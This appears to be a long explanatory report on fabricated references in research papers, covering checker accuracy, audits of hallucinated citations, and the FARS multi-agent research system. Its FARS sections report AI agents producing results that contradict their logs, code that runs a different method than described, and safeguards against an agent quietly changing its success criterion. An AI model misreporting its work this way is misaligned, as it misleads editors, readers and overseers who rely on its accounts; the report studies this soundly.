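A journal that rejected every paper with an unmatched reference would turn away more than half of its honest authors. If it rejected only papers with at least four unmatched references, it would turn away fewer than 1% of them, but it would also accept most papers with one invented reference. Even if the checker catches the invented reference, the journal would reject the paper only if at least three of the 39 genuine references also fail to match, which happens about 4% of the time.

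No single threshold solves this, so it makes more sense to let one flag trigger a manual check and to reject a paper only when a person has confirmed the fault. A sound paper with 40 references would get 0.8 false flags on average. If the checker screened all 200,000 papers that pass through the Hub each month, and all of them were sound and had 40 references, people would have to look up 160,000 genuine references.

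An editor can reduce that work by using the type of flag to decide which references to check first. Grounded AI, the company whose tool Nature used, treats a missing paper as especially suspicious when it should be easy to find, for example because scholarly databases index the journal. The Schleider entry would meet that test. An editor could reasonably leave a missing chapter from a 1970s book until last, because such a chapter may be hard to find even if it exists.

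The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent, which they often aren't. A paper on local history may cite 15 regional books that no database holds, and a parser that can't handle a journal's reference style may misread the whole list. A dozen false flags in one paper must therefore be more common than 1 in 70 billion. False flags are a less convincing explanation for Skuse's paper. Gemini identified seven of its references as invented, and Head Topics describes those seven as modern research on LLMs. Such work is usually online, although a very recent preprint may not have reached the databases yet.

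A much bigger question is whether 2% is realistic.

### How accurate the checkers are

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five freely available checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked each reference by hand and found 71 sound and 33 problematic. Li and colleagues ran a larger test on 2,392 references in PDF form. They left some genuine entries correct and altered others in a single field, such as the title, the year or the DOI. The table counts a reference as flagged if the checker called it bad and as accepted if the checker called it real.

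| Checker | Test | Genuine references flagged | Bad references accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 104 references | 36 of 71 (51%) | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| CheckIfExist | 104 references | 34 of 71 (48%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| Hallucinator | 104 references | 28 of 71 (39%) | 4 of 33 (12%) |
| HalRef | 104 references | 53 of 71 (75%) | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 104 references | 20 of 71 (28%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |
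| Hallucinator | 2,392 references | 99 of 579 (17%) | 588 of 800 (74%) |
| GPTZero | 2,392 references | 372 of 1,001 (37%) | 365 of 1,122 (33%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,392 references | 69 of 1,015 (7%) | 404 of 1,132 (36%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,392 references | 50 of 1,015 (5%) | 104 of 1,132 (9%) |
| CiteTracer | 2,392 references | 69 of 1,015 (7%) | 2 of 1,132 (0.2%) |

Every checker in the smaller test flagged more than a quarter of the genuine references. At the lowest rate, 28%, a paper with 40 genuine references would get about 11 flags on average, and 12 or more a little under half the time. An editor could therefore conclude almost nothing from a dozen flags without checking the references manually.

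Hallucinator, a free program that searches more than ten databases, accepted 12% of the bad references in one test and 74% in the other. The results probably differ because it mainly checks titles and authors, and many of the bad entries in Li and colleagues' test had errors only in the year, venue or identifier. Real fabrications usually contain more kinds of error. In 957 fabricated references that conference organisers had already caught, Li and colleagues found an average of 2.24 kinds of error per correctly detected entry. Their artificial test therefore probably exaggerates how many real fabrications a checker would miss.

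CiteTracer has the best figures, but the people who built it also designed the test and its categories. Its miss rate stayed fairly low on the 957 real cases, where it labelled 929 as hallucinated and the other 28 as doubtful. However, that set contains only bad references, so it can't be used to measure false alarms, and a program that flagged everything would score 100%. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) has the same limitation because it tests a checker on 100 known fabrications.

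*CiteAudit* (2026) offers a better kind of test, a public collection that, according to *MuninAI* (2026), contains 6,475 real references and 2,967 fabricated ones. *CiteAudit* criticizes many checkers as closed products whose performance outsiders can't reproduce. The same problem makes the 12 and the 24 hard to interpret.

Molecular Connections, which sells Integrity Manager, ran it on Badalova and Mayr's 104 references. The company reports over 20% higher accuracy than the best tool in the study and a false-positive rate almost 24% lower. It does not say whether these are percentages or percentage points, or whether "best" refers to Hallucinator, which had the highest accuracy, or HalluCiteChecker, which raised the fewest false alarms. Depending on what it means, Integrity Manager wrongly flagged between about 4% and about 30% of the genuine references. At 4%, it would mark fewer than two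 references as unverifiable, on average, in a list of 40 genuine ones. At 30%, it would mark 12 in that list and 24 in a list of 80, the same number as in Skuse's paper.

That is a reason to look up the 24 references, but hardly a defence of the chatbot paper, because Skuse knew that chatbots had written the list and the Hub had classified 12 references as fabricated.

Screening in practice seems to produce far fewer flags than the public tests suggest. Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations for a machine-learning conference and passed 9,000, or about 1.3%, to people. Even if all of those were genuine, the false-alarm rate would be far below the 37% in Li and colleagues' test. The publisher Frontiers flags about 5% of manuscripts for possible reference problems, including irrelevant and retracted works. If one flagged reference were enough to flag a manuscript,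 and the average paper had 40 references, its tool could be wrongly flagging at most about 0.13% of genuine references. These systems may be better than the free ones, or they may report only the most blatant cases, and it is impossible to tell which without a count of the bad references they miss.

Reported figures also differ this widely because people run the checks differently. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) reports fewer than five false alarms in 1,212 references. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes another automated checker. A model classified 379 of that checker's findings as 14% correct, 60% false alarms and 26% uncertain. Most of the problems came from references without DOIs in PDF papers, where the program relied on a simple title search. Its developers have since added a better matching method, so the 60% applies to an older version.

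The preprint *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects its own first version, which reported that 17% of citations in 50 survey papers on LLMs could not be resolved and took this as evidence of widespread hallucination. İlter repeated the audit using the LaTeX source files that produce the papers' PDFs and found that none of the 939 citations flagged earlier was fabricated. One cause of the error was a search pattern that captured extra text after valid DOIs, which made them invalid. The new audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

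Nine of those 13 were harder to catch than the Schleider entry because they matched the subject of a real work but had invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two had the real work's correct arXiv number. İlter's automated author comparison flagged only two of the nine. A checker that compared only titles would accept a cruder case GPTZero documents from a published paper, in which the title matches a real article, but the authors are "John Doe and Jane Smith" and the arXiv number belongs to a different paper.

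İlter's experience suggests that journals should check the source file when they have it. CiteTracer's results support this, because it wrongly called 6.8% of genuine references hallucinated when it checked PDFs and 3.3% when it checked structured files.

Most of the genuine works that checkers miss are ones that databases cover poorly. Nature's reporters examined the 100 most suspicious publications in their sample. They confirmed an invalid reference in 65, found that the references in 22 were genuine, and could not decide about the other 13, some of which cited articles in regional journals in languages other than English. Books and reports are also hard to check. Denny and colleagues classified 828 references whose authors appeared not to match the records of the ACM, a large computing society. Of these, 150 were working-group and similar reports that people cite in many different ways,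 and 188 were acceptable variants of real references. In another 229, the published PDF was correct but the ACM's extracted data were wrong.

This probably makes false alarms less common for an ordinary engineering paper in English than for work in history or a regional literature. It also means that a journal covering many fields, like IEEE Access, should not expect the same false-alarm rate for all its submissions.

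### What a clean reference list leaves unchecked

*MuninAI* credits Li and colleagues with distinguishing whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim. All the checkers above test only whether the source exists, so a genuine paper cited for a result it never reported would still pass.

An author can even put a fabricated source online. Bienz and colleagues could not find one cited paper at its stated location, but they found its exact title on ResearchGate, where anyone can open a profile and upload a manuscript. The upload had empty figures and bulleted lists in place of paragraphs, and it was dated the day of the submission deadline for the conference that accepted the citing paper. A search that counted any web page as confirmation would have accepted the reference. Bienz and colleagues therefore began opening the cited proceedings whenever they found a title only on ResearchGate.

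A reference checker also doesn't examine the research. If Skuse's chatbot paper had listed 40 real papers on solitons, the same software would have flagged nothing. Invented measurements pass just as easily, because no database records what an author should have measured.

Detectors of AI-written text look for statistical patterns in wording to judge whether a model produced the prose. The Hub contains one such tool, which Springer Nature developed to find AI-generated nonsense and donated to STM. Badalova and Mayr consider general text detectors unsuitable for finding hallucinated references because the detectors never look up the cited works.

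AI-text detectors also have a poor record. A detector that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written text in the company's own tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and OpenAI withdrew it that July. Later detectors may be much better, but The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* still describes reliable identification as difficult. R&D World reports that both people and software struggle to recognise generated text. Plenty of people use vague wording, stock connecting phrases and groups of three. Head Topics reports that Skuse's chatbot paper had these traits too, but not enough of them for an expert to conclude at once that an AI had written it.

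An AI-text detector with a 9% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 90 of every 1,000 human-written papers. If a journal wrongly flags a reference, the author can settle the matter by sending the editor a copy of the cited work. Authors have no comparable proof that they wrote their own prose, although drafts and notes might help.

Even a perfect text detector would not have shown that Skuse's experiment was imaginary. Bienz and colleagues describe a researcher who runs a valid experiment, has a model turn notes on the findings into a paragraph, and checks the text. A detector would correctly flag that paragraph even though the science was sound.

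## The second paper, produced by an automated research system

For his other manuscript, Skuse used FARS, a system that carries out a study before writing it up. It consists of several agents, which are language models working in a loop. An agent picks an action, such as running a search or a piece of code, and uses the result to pick the next one. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Analemma, divides research among these agents in four stages: ideation, planning, experiment and writing. The agents hand over their work as files in a shared workspace, where the proposals, code, logs and results stay after the paper is complete.

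Those files are the main difference from the chatbot paper, for which ChatGPT and Gemini only had to write results that sounded right. FARS has a record of what its code produced, and software can compare the manuscript with that record.

### From a topic to a manuscript

Suppose the question is whether a language model trained on simulated light pulses can predict a soliton's shape further along an optical fibre. (This is an invented example, close to Skuse's subject.)

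Ideation turns the topic into a proposal. A lead agent searches open-access papers and public code repositories, and another agent summarises the methods, results and limitations of the work found. The lead agent uses these summaries to look for research gaps and list possible studies, while a "peer discussion" agent argues against the studies to eliminate weak ideas early. The lead agent then writes a proposal around a single hypothesis, perhaps that the language model predicts the pulse more accurately than a small conventional neural network. The proposal also covers related work, the experimental design and the result that would count as success. An evaluation agent accepts the proposal, rejects it or returns it for revision.

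If drafts keep failing this check, a "circuit breaker" selects the best one so far to prevent the system from revising forever. A proposal can therefore become a paper without the evaluation agent's approval.

Planning turns the proposal into a list of tasks. Tang and colleagues added this stage because language models given a long job tend to attempt it all at once, or to call it finished after a superficial try. The planning agent sorts the work into five kinds of task, each with ordered steps. In the soliton project, the tasks would be to set up the simulation software, train the conventional network as a comparison, train the language model, decide whether the results support the hypothesis, and only then plan further analysis, such as longer fibres. Software checks the plan's format, required fields and task order, and sends the plan back if any of these is wrong. These checks can catch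 a misplaced task, but they wouldn't reveal that the conventional network was a poor choice of comparison.

In the experiment stage, a control program hands out these tasks one at a time. For each task, the experiment agent first writes a plan, and a review agent checks it against the proposal until it approves. The experiment agent then does the work and assesses the result, and a fixed program checks that the output is complete. Tang and colleagues don't let the experiment agent control the task list because an agent that both runs an experiment and reports on it could change the criterion for success unnoticed. If the main result does not support the hypothesis, the system skips the extra analysis and can write up a negative result. The stage produces a set of results in a fixed location, along with the code and logs.

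The writing stage starts from all of these files. An analysis agent draws up a blueprint that links each central claim to the experiments and literature supporting it. It also prepares the figures. For graphs of results, it runs plotting scripts on the saved data. For diagrams of the method, it gives a written description to Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, then refines the picture using comments from a model that can interpret images. The writing agent drafts the manuscript section by section, checks the references, figures and tables, and compares the numbers with the saved results. A final review checks for overstated claims.

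Comparing the numbers in the manuscript with those in the results file is probably the most reliable of these checks, because they either match or they don't. Many of the others depend on one language model's opinion of another's work, and the two may miss the same errors. None of the checks involves a physicist or any other person.

### Skuse's run

Skuse says he had a proposal 21 minutes after giving FARS his topic, and a finished paper within a day. The run that Tang and colleagues describe started from nine AI topics and took no user requests, so Skuse presumably used a version that accepts a topic.

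Solitons suit an automated research system better than most topics in optics because physicists have equations for how these pulses travel, and a computer can solve them without a laser or a laboratory. A real study is therefore possible, but nobody independent has checked whether this one's results are correct. If Skuse's run left the same files as the public one, a physicist could rerun the code and see whether it gives the numbers in the paper, which can't be done for the chatbot paper.

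Skuse then replaced the notice disclosing the system's role with his own name. Analemma is more cautious with its own papers. It posts all of them on a website that identifies them as the system's work, but it had submitted only three to arXiv, each after a person checked the facts, the citations, the disclosure of AI authorship and whether the paper matched the saved files. Even that review is a modest safeguard, since a reviewer had earlier raised an integrity complaint about one of the three.

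### Where the faults may have come from

Mahoney found no fabricated citations, but did find many preprints among the references and meaningless labels and stray marks in the figures. The system's design suggests an explanation for each finding, but these explanations are inferences because nobody has published the files from Skuse's run.

The references probably existed because FARS collected papers before writing and checked its citations afterwards. Other automated research systems also retrieve references instead of recalling them. The AI Scientist, for instance, takes its citations from the Semantic Scholar index, according to The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*.

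The same search could explain the preprints. An agent limited to open-access papers can't read an article in a subscription journal, but it can read the free copy that the researchers posted on arXiv, and it may then cite that copy. Skuse's topic would also have added preprints to the list, because much of the research on language models is recent and appears first as preprints. A second run could help separate the two causes. If FARS wrote about solitons without mentioning language models and still cited mostly preprints, the search would be the more likely cause.

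The image generator probably caused the odd labels. It draws a label the same way it draws a lens, so the letters can look right without spelling anything. Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals* describes a published figure of a rat with labels such as "dissiliced" and "testtomcels", which several reviewers either missed or did not report. In 2026, the New England Journal of Medicine retracted a report whose authors had used an AI tool to move a ruler in a photograph. According to Futurism's *New England Journal of Medicine Retracts Paper*, the numbers on the ruler were in a nonsensical order.

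FARS was also working outside its field. Its developers restrict it to AI and machine learning, and the library of instructions its agents consult covers 19 areas of machine-learning practice. A model reviewing a diagram of an optical system might detect that the boxes line up but miss a label that means nothing in optics.

A plotting script may instead have left variables' internal names on the axes of a graph, which would also look meaningless to an editor. This would matter more, because readers can't tell what was measured if the labels on a graph of results are meaningless. A garbled diagram of the method is embarrassing, but the results can still be sound. 林 does not report which kind of figure Mahoney meant.

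It is less surprising that the integrity software missed the labels, because image checks often look for reused pictures and a newly generated diagram is not a copy. 林 cites a May 2026 interview in which the research integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik predicted that AI-generated research images would become harder to catch by eye and by searching for duplicates, and recommended checking the original data. This should be unusually easy for a FARS paper because the system saves its data as it goes, but an editor has to know that the files exist and ask for them.

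### The objection to preprints

IEEE Access's public description of its checks sets no limit on preprints. Mahoney's objection therefore looks like an editor's judgment about whether the cited works are sufficient, and an author would have had trouble predicting what she would accept.

There is a good case for being strict. Preprint servers screen submissions but don't ask experts to assess each paper, and AI has made the screening harder. The engineering server engrXiv (2025) reports that submissions rose from about 60 a month to nearly 200, and that its moderators struggle to separate people's work from generated filler. arXiv received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025, according to Data & Society, and its rejection rate has climbed sharply since 2023. Some of the new papers are fluent, full of citations and meaningless, and moderators often can't spot them without reading closely.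 MIT describes a preprint on African millipedes that was discovered because its references credited researchers with papers they had never written. An author can cite such a preprint correctly and still be relying on made-up work.

Preprints also change. İlter withdrew the claim of widespread hallucination made in the first version of a preprint on phantom citations. Anyone who had cited that version would now have a reference that exists and passes every software check but leads to a page retracting the claim. Authors can reduce this problem by citing a particular version, since arXiv keeps the old ones. İlter also corrected the record quickly, which journals don't always do.

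However, some fields could hardly function under a strict rule. The FARS developers' own paper lists 34 references, and 26 of them (76%) are to arXiv. If IEEE Access applied Mahoney's objection consistently, it would presumably reject the paper describing the system as well as the one the system wrote. The developers posted their paper on 30 June 2026 and revised it on 13 July. Publishing within four to six weeks is fast for an academic journal, but researchers who wait for the reviewed version of everything will still be less up to date on AI than their competitors.

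A preprint in a reference list may also have a reviewed version that the list doesn't mention. Tang and colleagues, for example, cite The AI Scientist only through preprints, although its findings have since appeared in Nature. An editor would need to look for published versions before rejecting a paper on these grounds, and neither 林 nor Head Topics mentions Mahoney doing so.

Peer review does not guarantee quality either. In 2014 IEEE and the publisher Springer removed more than 120 computer-generated papers from their websites, and in January Fortune (2026) reported that invented citations had survived review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. These failures are a reason not to treat every journal article as safe, but they are no reason to trust a preprint, because review that sometimes fails is still better than no review.

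A high share of preprints therefore shows that a paper may rest on unreviewed work, but it is weak evidence about the paper's own experiment and almost useless for identifying an AI author, since human AI researchers cite the same way. Counting preprints also ignores how the paper uses them. An error in a preprint matters little if the paper cites it only to mention that others have worked on the same question, but it could invalidate the whole study if the simulation uses an equation that appears only in that preprint. It seems more useful for an editor to ask the author which conclusions depend on unreviewed work than to rely on a percentage.

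For a paper on solitons, though, there is a better argument for Mahoney's position. Physicists have published journal articles on optical solitons since the 1970s, so a reference list made up mostly of preprints suggests that the author has missed much of that literature. Other FARS papers have had this fault. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) analysed automated reviews of the first 103 papers from the system's public run and found that complaints about missing related work were disproportionately common for the weaker papers. On this argument, the problem with Skuse's manuscript is that it left out relevant journal articles, and deleting half the preprints would not have fixed that.

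### How reviewers rated the system's other papers

Skuse's manuscript is a single example, but Analemma has published an evaluation of many more. Starting on 12 February 2026, FARS ran in public for 417 hours and wrote 166 papers on AI. The company estimates that computing and model use cost about $186,000, or $1,120 a paper, roughly half what IEEE Access charges to publish one. That figure excludes the cost of developing the system, and the reviewers were unpaid volunteers.

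On average, a paper appeared every two and a half hours. This is consistent with Skuse's wait of up to a day because FARS works on several projects at once. If a typical project took a full day, about ten must have been under way at any time.

Analemma advertised for reviewers on social media, received 583 applications and chose 88 people, mostly doctoral students. Fifty-five of them delivered 282 usable reviews, covering 140 of the papers. The reviewers could see each paper's code, logs and raw output. They used the rating scale of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which runs from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with a 6 meaning the paper is good enough to accept.

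The mean rating was 3.17. About half of the ratings were 0 or 2, 31.2% were 4, 17.7% were 6, and none were 8 or 10. These ratings may be higher than conference reviewers would give, because Analemma told its reviewers not to penalise short papers and to treat a carefully tested negative result as a full contribution.

The evaluation provides little evidence of a group of FARS papers that reviewers independently agree are good enough to accept. Sixteen papers, or 11.4% of those reviewed, averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with two or three reviews, only two received a 6 from every reviewer. Those 95 papers received 36 sixes in 237 reviews. If the sixes had been distributed at random, we would expect about one paper to receive only sixes, which is hardly different from two.

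Reviewers rated the papers higher for presentation (an average of 2.46 on a scale from 1 to 4) than for soundness (2.15) or contribution (2.00). Nearly all the reviews (92.9%), including all 50 that gave a 6, criticised the experiments, most often because they covered too few datasets or settings. This suggests that another month of experiments would improve a FARS paper much more than another month of work on the prose.

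There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Analemma recruited the reviewers, and they chose which papers to review. Two of the 55, Xiangkun Hu and Xiangyang Liu, work for the company and co-wrote the paper reporting the evaluation with four others. If they each wrote the five to ten reviews that the company requested, they account for 4% to 7% of the total, so they can't have changed the average much. The low ratings also give little sign that the reviewers were trying to please the company. Reviewers used a language model for 74.5% of the reviews, mainly to polish or summarise, by their own account.

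Tang and colleagues also ran the papers through the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated service, which gave them a mean score of 5.00, compared with 3.23 when they averaged the human ratings paper by paper. Pal and Mueller relied on the same service when they described 75.7% of their 103 papers as "acceptable", meaning a score between 5 and 6. That label is too generous, since 6 is the mark for acceptance and the human reviewers scored the papers considerably lower. The automated ratings may be of some use for comparing systems. FARS received a higher automated rating than six other systems, including The AI Scientist at 2.29, but the papers covered different problems and two of the other systems had only three papers each.

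Reviewers recorded a formal integrity violation in 47 of the 282 reviews (16.7%), covering 39 papers (27.9% of those reviewed). Violations were more common in reviews with low scores, appearing in 43.5% of those that gave a 0 and only one of the 50 that gave a 6. Tang and colleagues then had a language model sort the text of all the reviews by type of fault. It found at least one such fault in 44% of them, including many that reviewers had treated as ordinary weaknesses.

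| Fault | Reviews describing it | Of these, reviews with a formal violation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed or biased experimental design | 64 (22.7%) | 22 |
| Contradictions within the paper | 37 (13.1%) | 19 |
| Vague or overconfident writing | 31 (11.0%) | 4 |
| Invented or misdescribed methods | 22 (7.8%) | 20 |
| Fabricated or untraceable results | 21 (7.4%) | 16 |
| Hallucinated citations | 16 (5.7%) | 13 |
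| Errors in mathematics or logic | 7 (2.5%) | 3 |
| False claims of novelty | 5 (1.8%) | 1 |

The last column adds up to 98 because many of the 47 reviews that recorded a violation described more than one fault. The 13 reviews in the citation row may therefore have recorded a violation for another reason.

The 5.7% is a share of reviews, not of references. Since no paper had more than three reviewers, the 16 reviews cover between six and 16 papers, or 4% to 11% of those reviewed. If 16 papers each had three bad references, and every paper reviewed listed 30 references, the rate would be 48 in 4,200, or about 1%. Reviewers may have missed some, but this is still far below the 35.3% that Topaz and colleagues found for 2026 models working from memory. Analemma's definition is also broader than theirs, because it includes real papers cited for claims they do not make. We should therefore expect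 most FARS papers to contain no fabricated citations, as Mahoney found with Skuse's manuscript.

The rows on methods and results raise more concern about the soliton study. FARS compares its numbers with the saved output, yet reviewers found results that contradicted the logs or could not be traced to any file. They also found papers whose code ran a different method from the one described. The reviewers could find these faults because they had the code and logs, whereas Mahoney's tools worked from the manuscript.

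## How often fabricated citations and AI-written papers get through

IEEE Access rejected Skuse's chatbot paper, but other journals and conferences have published thousands of papers with invented references. These are still a small share of all papers, with estimates for 2025 ranging from about 0.2% in a large biomedical library to 3.7% at one language technology conference. Audits that compare different years found steep increases. These findings give some support to the IEEE integrity manager's warning about the scientific record, but estimates of the problem's size depend heavily on how it is measured.

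### Invented references in biomedical papers

In May 2026, The Lancet published the largest search for individual fabricated citations, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the test of 26 models' references. His team took about 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 from the open-access part of PubMed Central (PMC), a free library of biomedical articles.

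CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes how the fake references were identified. For each reference with an identifier, software compared the identifier's record with the details in the citing paper. A mismatch could mean an invented work or just a wrong identifier, so the software then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated only if none of them had the work.

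Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 (about one in 24,000) were fabricated. They appeared in 2,810 papers, 2,564 of which had only one or two. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share grew to one in 458 for 2025, and papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 put it at one in 277.

That is a tenfold rise, although news reports usually call it twelvefold, comparing about four fabrications per 10,000 papers in 2023 with 51.3 at the end of 2025. CIDRAP gives a rate of 56.9 per 10,000 for early 2026, but one paper in 277 is 36 per 10,000. The higher rates therefore seem to count fabricated references rather than papers, and some papers have several.

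The automated system had a precision of 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged may be genuine. It probably missed a much larger number of fabrications, but according to Practical Neurology, the team did not estimate recall, the share of all fabrications that the system found. The audit also left out references without a usable identifier. Badalova and Mayr put the total at 125.6 million references, so 28.5 million went unchecked. Invented references are probably more likely than real ones to lack an identifier, so fabrications may well be more common in the unchecked group.

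The audit could not determine who or what invented the references. Some of the pattern suggests paper mills. In 2025, one surgical journal published 11 papers with the same two core authors, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. But the sharpest increase came in mid-2024, after chatbots were already in wide use. Topaz's team attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days that typically pass between submission and publication. That explains only part of the delay, since 200 days after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was June 2023.

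### An estimate from 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured the share of references they could not match to a real work and compared it with the share before chatbots. This meant they did not have to decide whether any particular reference was invented.

Their 2.5 million papers came from PMC and the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences). They searched for each reference's title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and corrected badly extracted titles, and a Google Scholar search found some of the remaining references.

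The share of references that failed this search was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated it as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess above it as hallucinated. For example, if 1% of references failed before 2023 and 1.4% fail now, the estimate is that 0.4% are hallucinated, even though nobody can tell which of the failed references are invented.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PMC, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. That month's total was about 12,700 references, nearly two-thirds of them in PMC. Assuming that the trends would continue to December, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025.

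They consider this a lower bound because they checked only titles. A reference with a real title and invented authors would pass. They also accepted a work as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing its title, so an invented reference that other papers had copied could count as genuine.

The estimate could also be too high, because the method attributes to AI anything that has made references harder to match since 2022. For instance, authors may now cite more software documentation or more preprints too new for the databases. The Google Scholar search should reduce this problem but can't rule it out.

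Zhao and colleagues have other evidence that language models are responsible. Fields of arXiv research with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same relationship held across individual papers. The steep rise on arXiv also began in mid-2024. Preprints are posted without months of waiting for a journal's decision, so publication delays can't explain that timing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that researchers first used chatbots to improve their prose and turned to them for references only later, when search and research tools arrived.

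The share of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by only 0.02 to 2 percentage points, depending on the collection, while the share with up to a tenth unmatched rose by 1.4 to 7.4 points. Most of the growth therefore came from papers with a few bad references among many good ones. Such papers are harder to notice than Skuse's chatbot paper, which had at least 12 references flagged.

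### Smaller samples and AI conferences

Nature's reporters worked with the company Grounded AI on a sample of just over 4,000 publications from 2025. The sample contained equal numbers from five large publishers and covered all their subjects, according to Naddaf and Quill. Grounded AI had generated 20,000 synthetic papers to learn which reference errors models typically make, and it used the results to rank the publications by risk.

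Sixty-five publications, all among the 100 riskiest, had a confirmed invalid reference, or about 1.6% of the sample. The published estimate of more than 110,000 affected works comes from applying that rate to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025. Even if the sample represents all publishing, sampling error alone gives a range of about 90,000 to 145,000.

The reporters' figure is probably too low, because the software found some risk in a few hundred more publications that nobody checked. The sample also excluded smaller publishers, which have less money for screening. But the reporters did not examine a comparable sample from before 2023, so they can't show how many of the 65 papers would have had an untraceable reference anyway.

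Several audits have focused on computer science. GPTZero checked 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and, according to The Decoder, confirmed at least 100 hallucinated references in 51 papers, or 1.1% of those checked. Fortune reported 53 papers and hundreds of references. Each paper had at least three reviewers, and the conference accepted only about a quarter of submissions.

GPTZero sells a reference checker and used the audit to promote it, so it had an interest in finding many fabrications. However, it published examples that readers can look up. It may also have missed many fabrications, since its checker accepted a third of the bad references in Li and colleagues' test.

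Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined nearly 18,000 papers from computational linguistics conferences. They flagged 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%) for possibly fabricated citations. At EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, the share reached 3.7% in 2025. The flags came from software that may have misread some references, so the percentages are uncertain. The increase is more certain, because the software would presumably have misread references in both years.

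In computing education, Denny and colleagues counted only references that they could show to be fabricated, so their small totals are a deliberate minimum. Of 464 candidates, they counted 30, in 14 papers. The SIGCSE Technical Symposium had three such references in its 2025 proceedings and 17 in 2026.

### Why the estimates differ

| Audit | Papers examined | Unit counted | Result | Likely error |
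|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz's team in The Lancet | 2.5 million, biomedical | Papers | 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 | Too low |
| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000, all subjects | Papers | 1.6% in 2025 | Probably too low |
| GPTZero | 4,841, machine learning | Papers | 1.1% in 2025 | Probably too low |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | Nearly 18,000, computational linguistics | Papers | 2.6% in 2025 | Possibly too high |
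| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million, mostly preprints | References | 0.21% to 1.91% in August 2025 | Unclear |

Fabrication rates are normally much higher per paper than per reference because a paper has many references. If 0.1% of references were fabricated and scattered at random among papers with 40 references each, about 4% of papers would contain at least one. The share would be lower if the fabricated references were concentrated in fewer papers.

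The biggest disagreement is between two estimates for the same library, PMC, and it remains after converting them to the same unit. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers in late 2025, with an average of 39 references checked per paper, or about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% a few months earlier, roughly 20 times as much.

Part of the gap must come from the references without identifiers, which only Zhao and colleagues included. Topaz's team also needed evidence that each reference was fabricated, whereas a statistical excess includes fabricated references that nobody could individually prove were fake, along with any genuine works that became harder to match. İlter's corrected audit of survey papers on language models found 0.14% of references fabricated, lower than the 0.39% Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, but İlter examined a much narrower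 set of papers.

For journals in general, the figure from Nature's reporters seems the best guide, because they confirmed the cases by hand and did not restrict the search to references with identifiers. Their rate for 2025 was about seven times that of Topaz's team. So perhaps one or two in every hundred papers from 2025 cite something that does not exist. The Lancet audit is more useful for the trend, because it applied one method to more than three years of papers.

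### What moderators and journals remove

Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators do not systematically check references, so they presumably rejected these manuscripts for other faults that tend to accompany hallucinated references. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the hallucinated references passed moderation.

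In another test, Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and checked the versions that journals eventually published. They found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

However, that sample includes only accepted manuscripts. Suppose authors submit 100 manuscripts with invented references, and journals reject 90 because of them. If eight or nine of the ten published papers still contain the references, a study of published papers will find that journals rarely remove them, even though the journals stopped 90% of the affected manuscripts. The 85.3% figure shows that reviewers and copy editors seldom fix bad references in papers that are accepted, but it doesn't measure how well journals screen submissions.

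Some evidence suggests that screening stops many fabricated references before publication. Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, told Nature that the company's tool flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in published work. Grounded AI sells that tool, and the publishers that try it may be the ones with the worst problem. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She finds suspicious references with plagiarism software and checks them herself.

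A rejected author can also try another journal, so every journal that doesn't check references makes screening elsewhere less effective. Journals at most levels of prestige have published fabricated references. In PMC, Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates of them in the least influential tenth of journals and the lowest in the most influential tenth, with no consistent trend in between.

### How a false reference spreads

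A 2025 paper in an open-access cancer journal compared ways of connecting the ureters to a piece of bowel, an operation that gives urine a new route out of the body. Topaz's team checked 30 of its references and found that 18 were invented. The invented references fitted the narrow surgical topic, named real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024. HealthDay quotes Topaz as saying that other papers already cite some of them.

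Google Scholar helps fabricated references spread because it can list a work that it has found only in other papers' references. An author who searches for the title to check it will find an entry with authors and a year, and may take that as confirmation that the work exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries for works that they could not link to any real publication.

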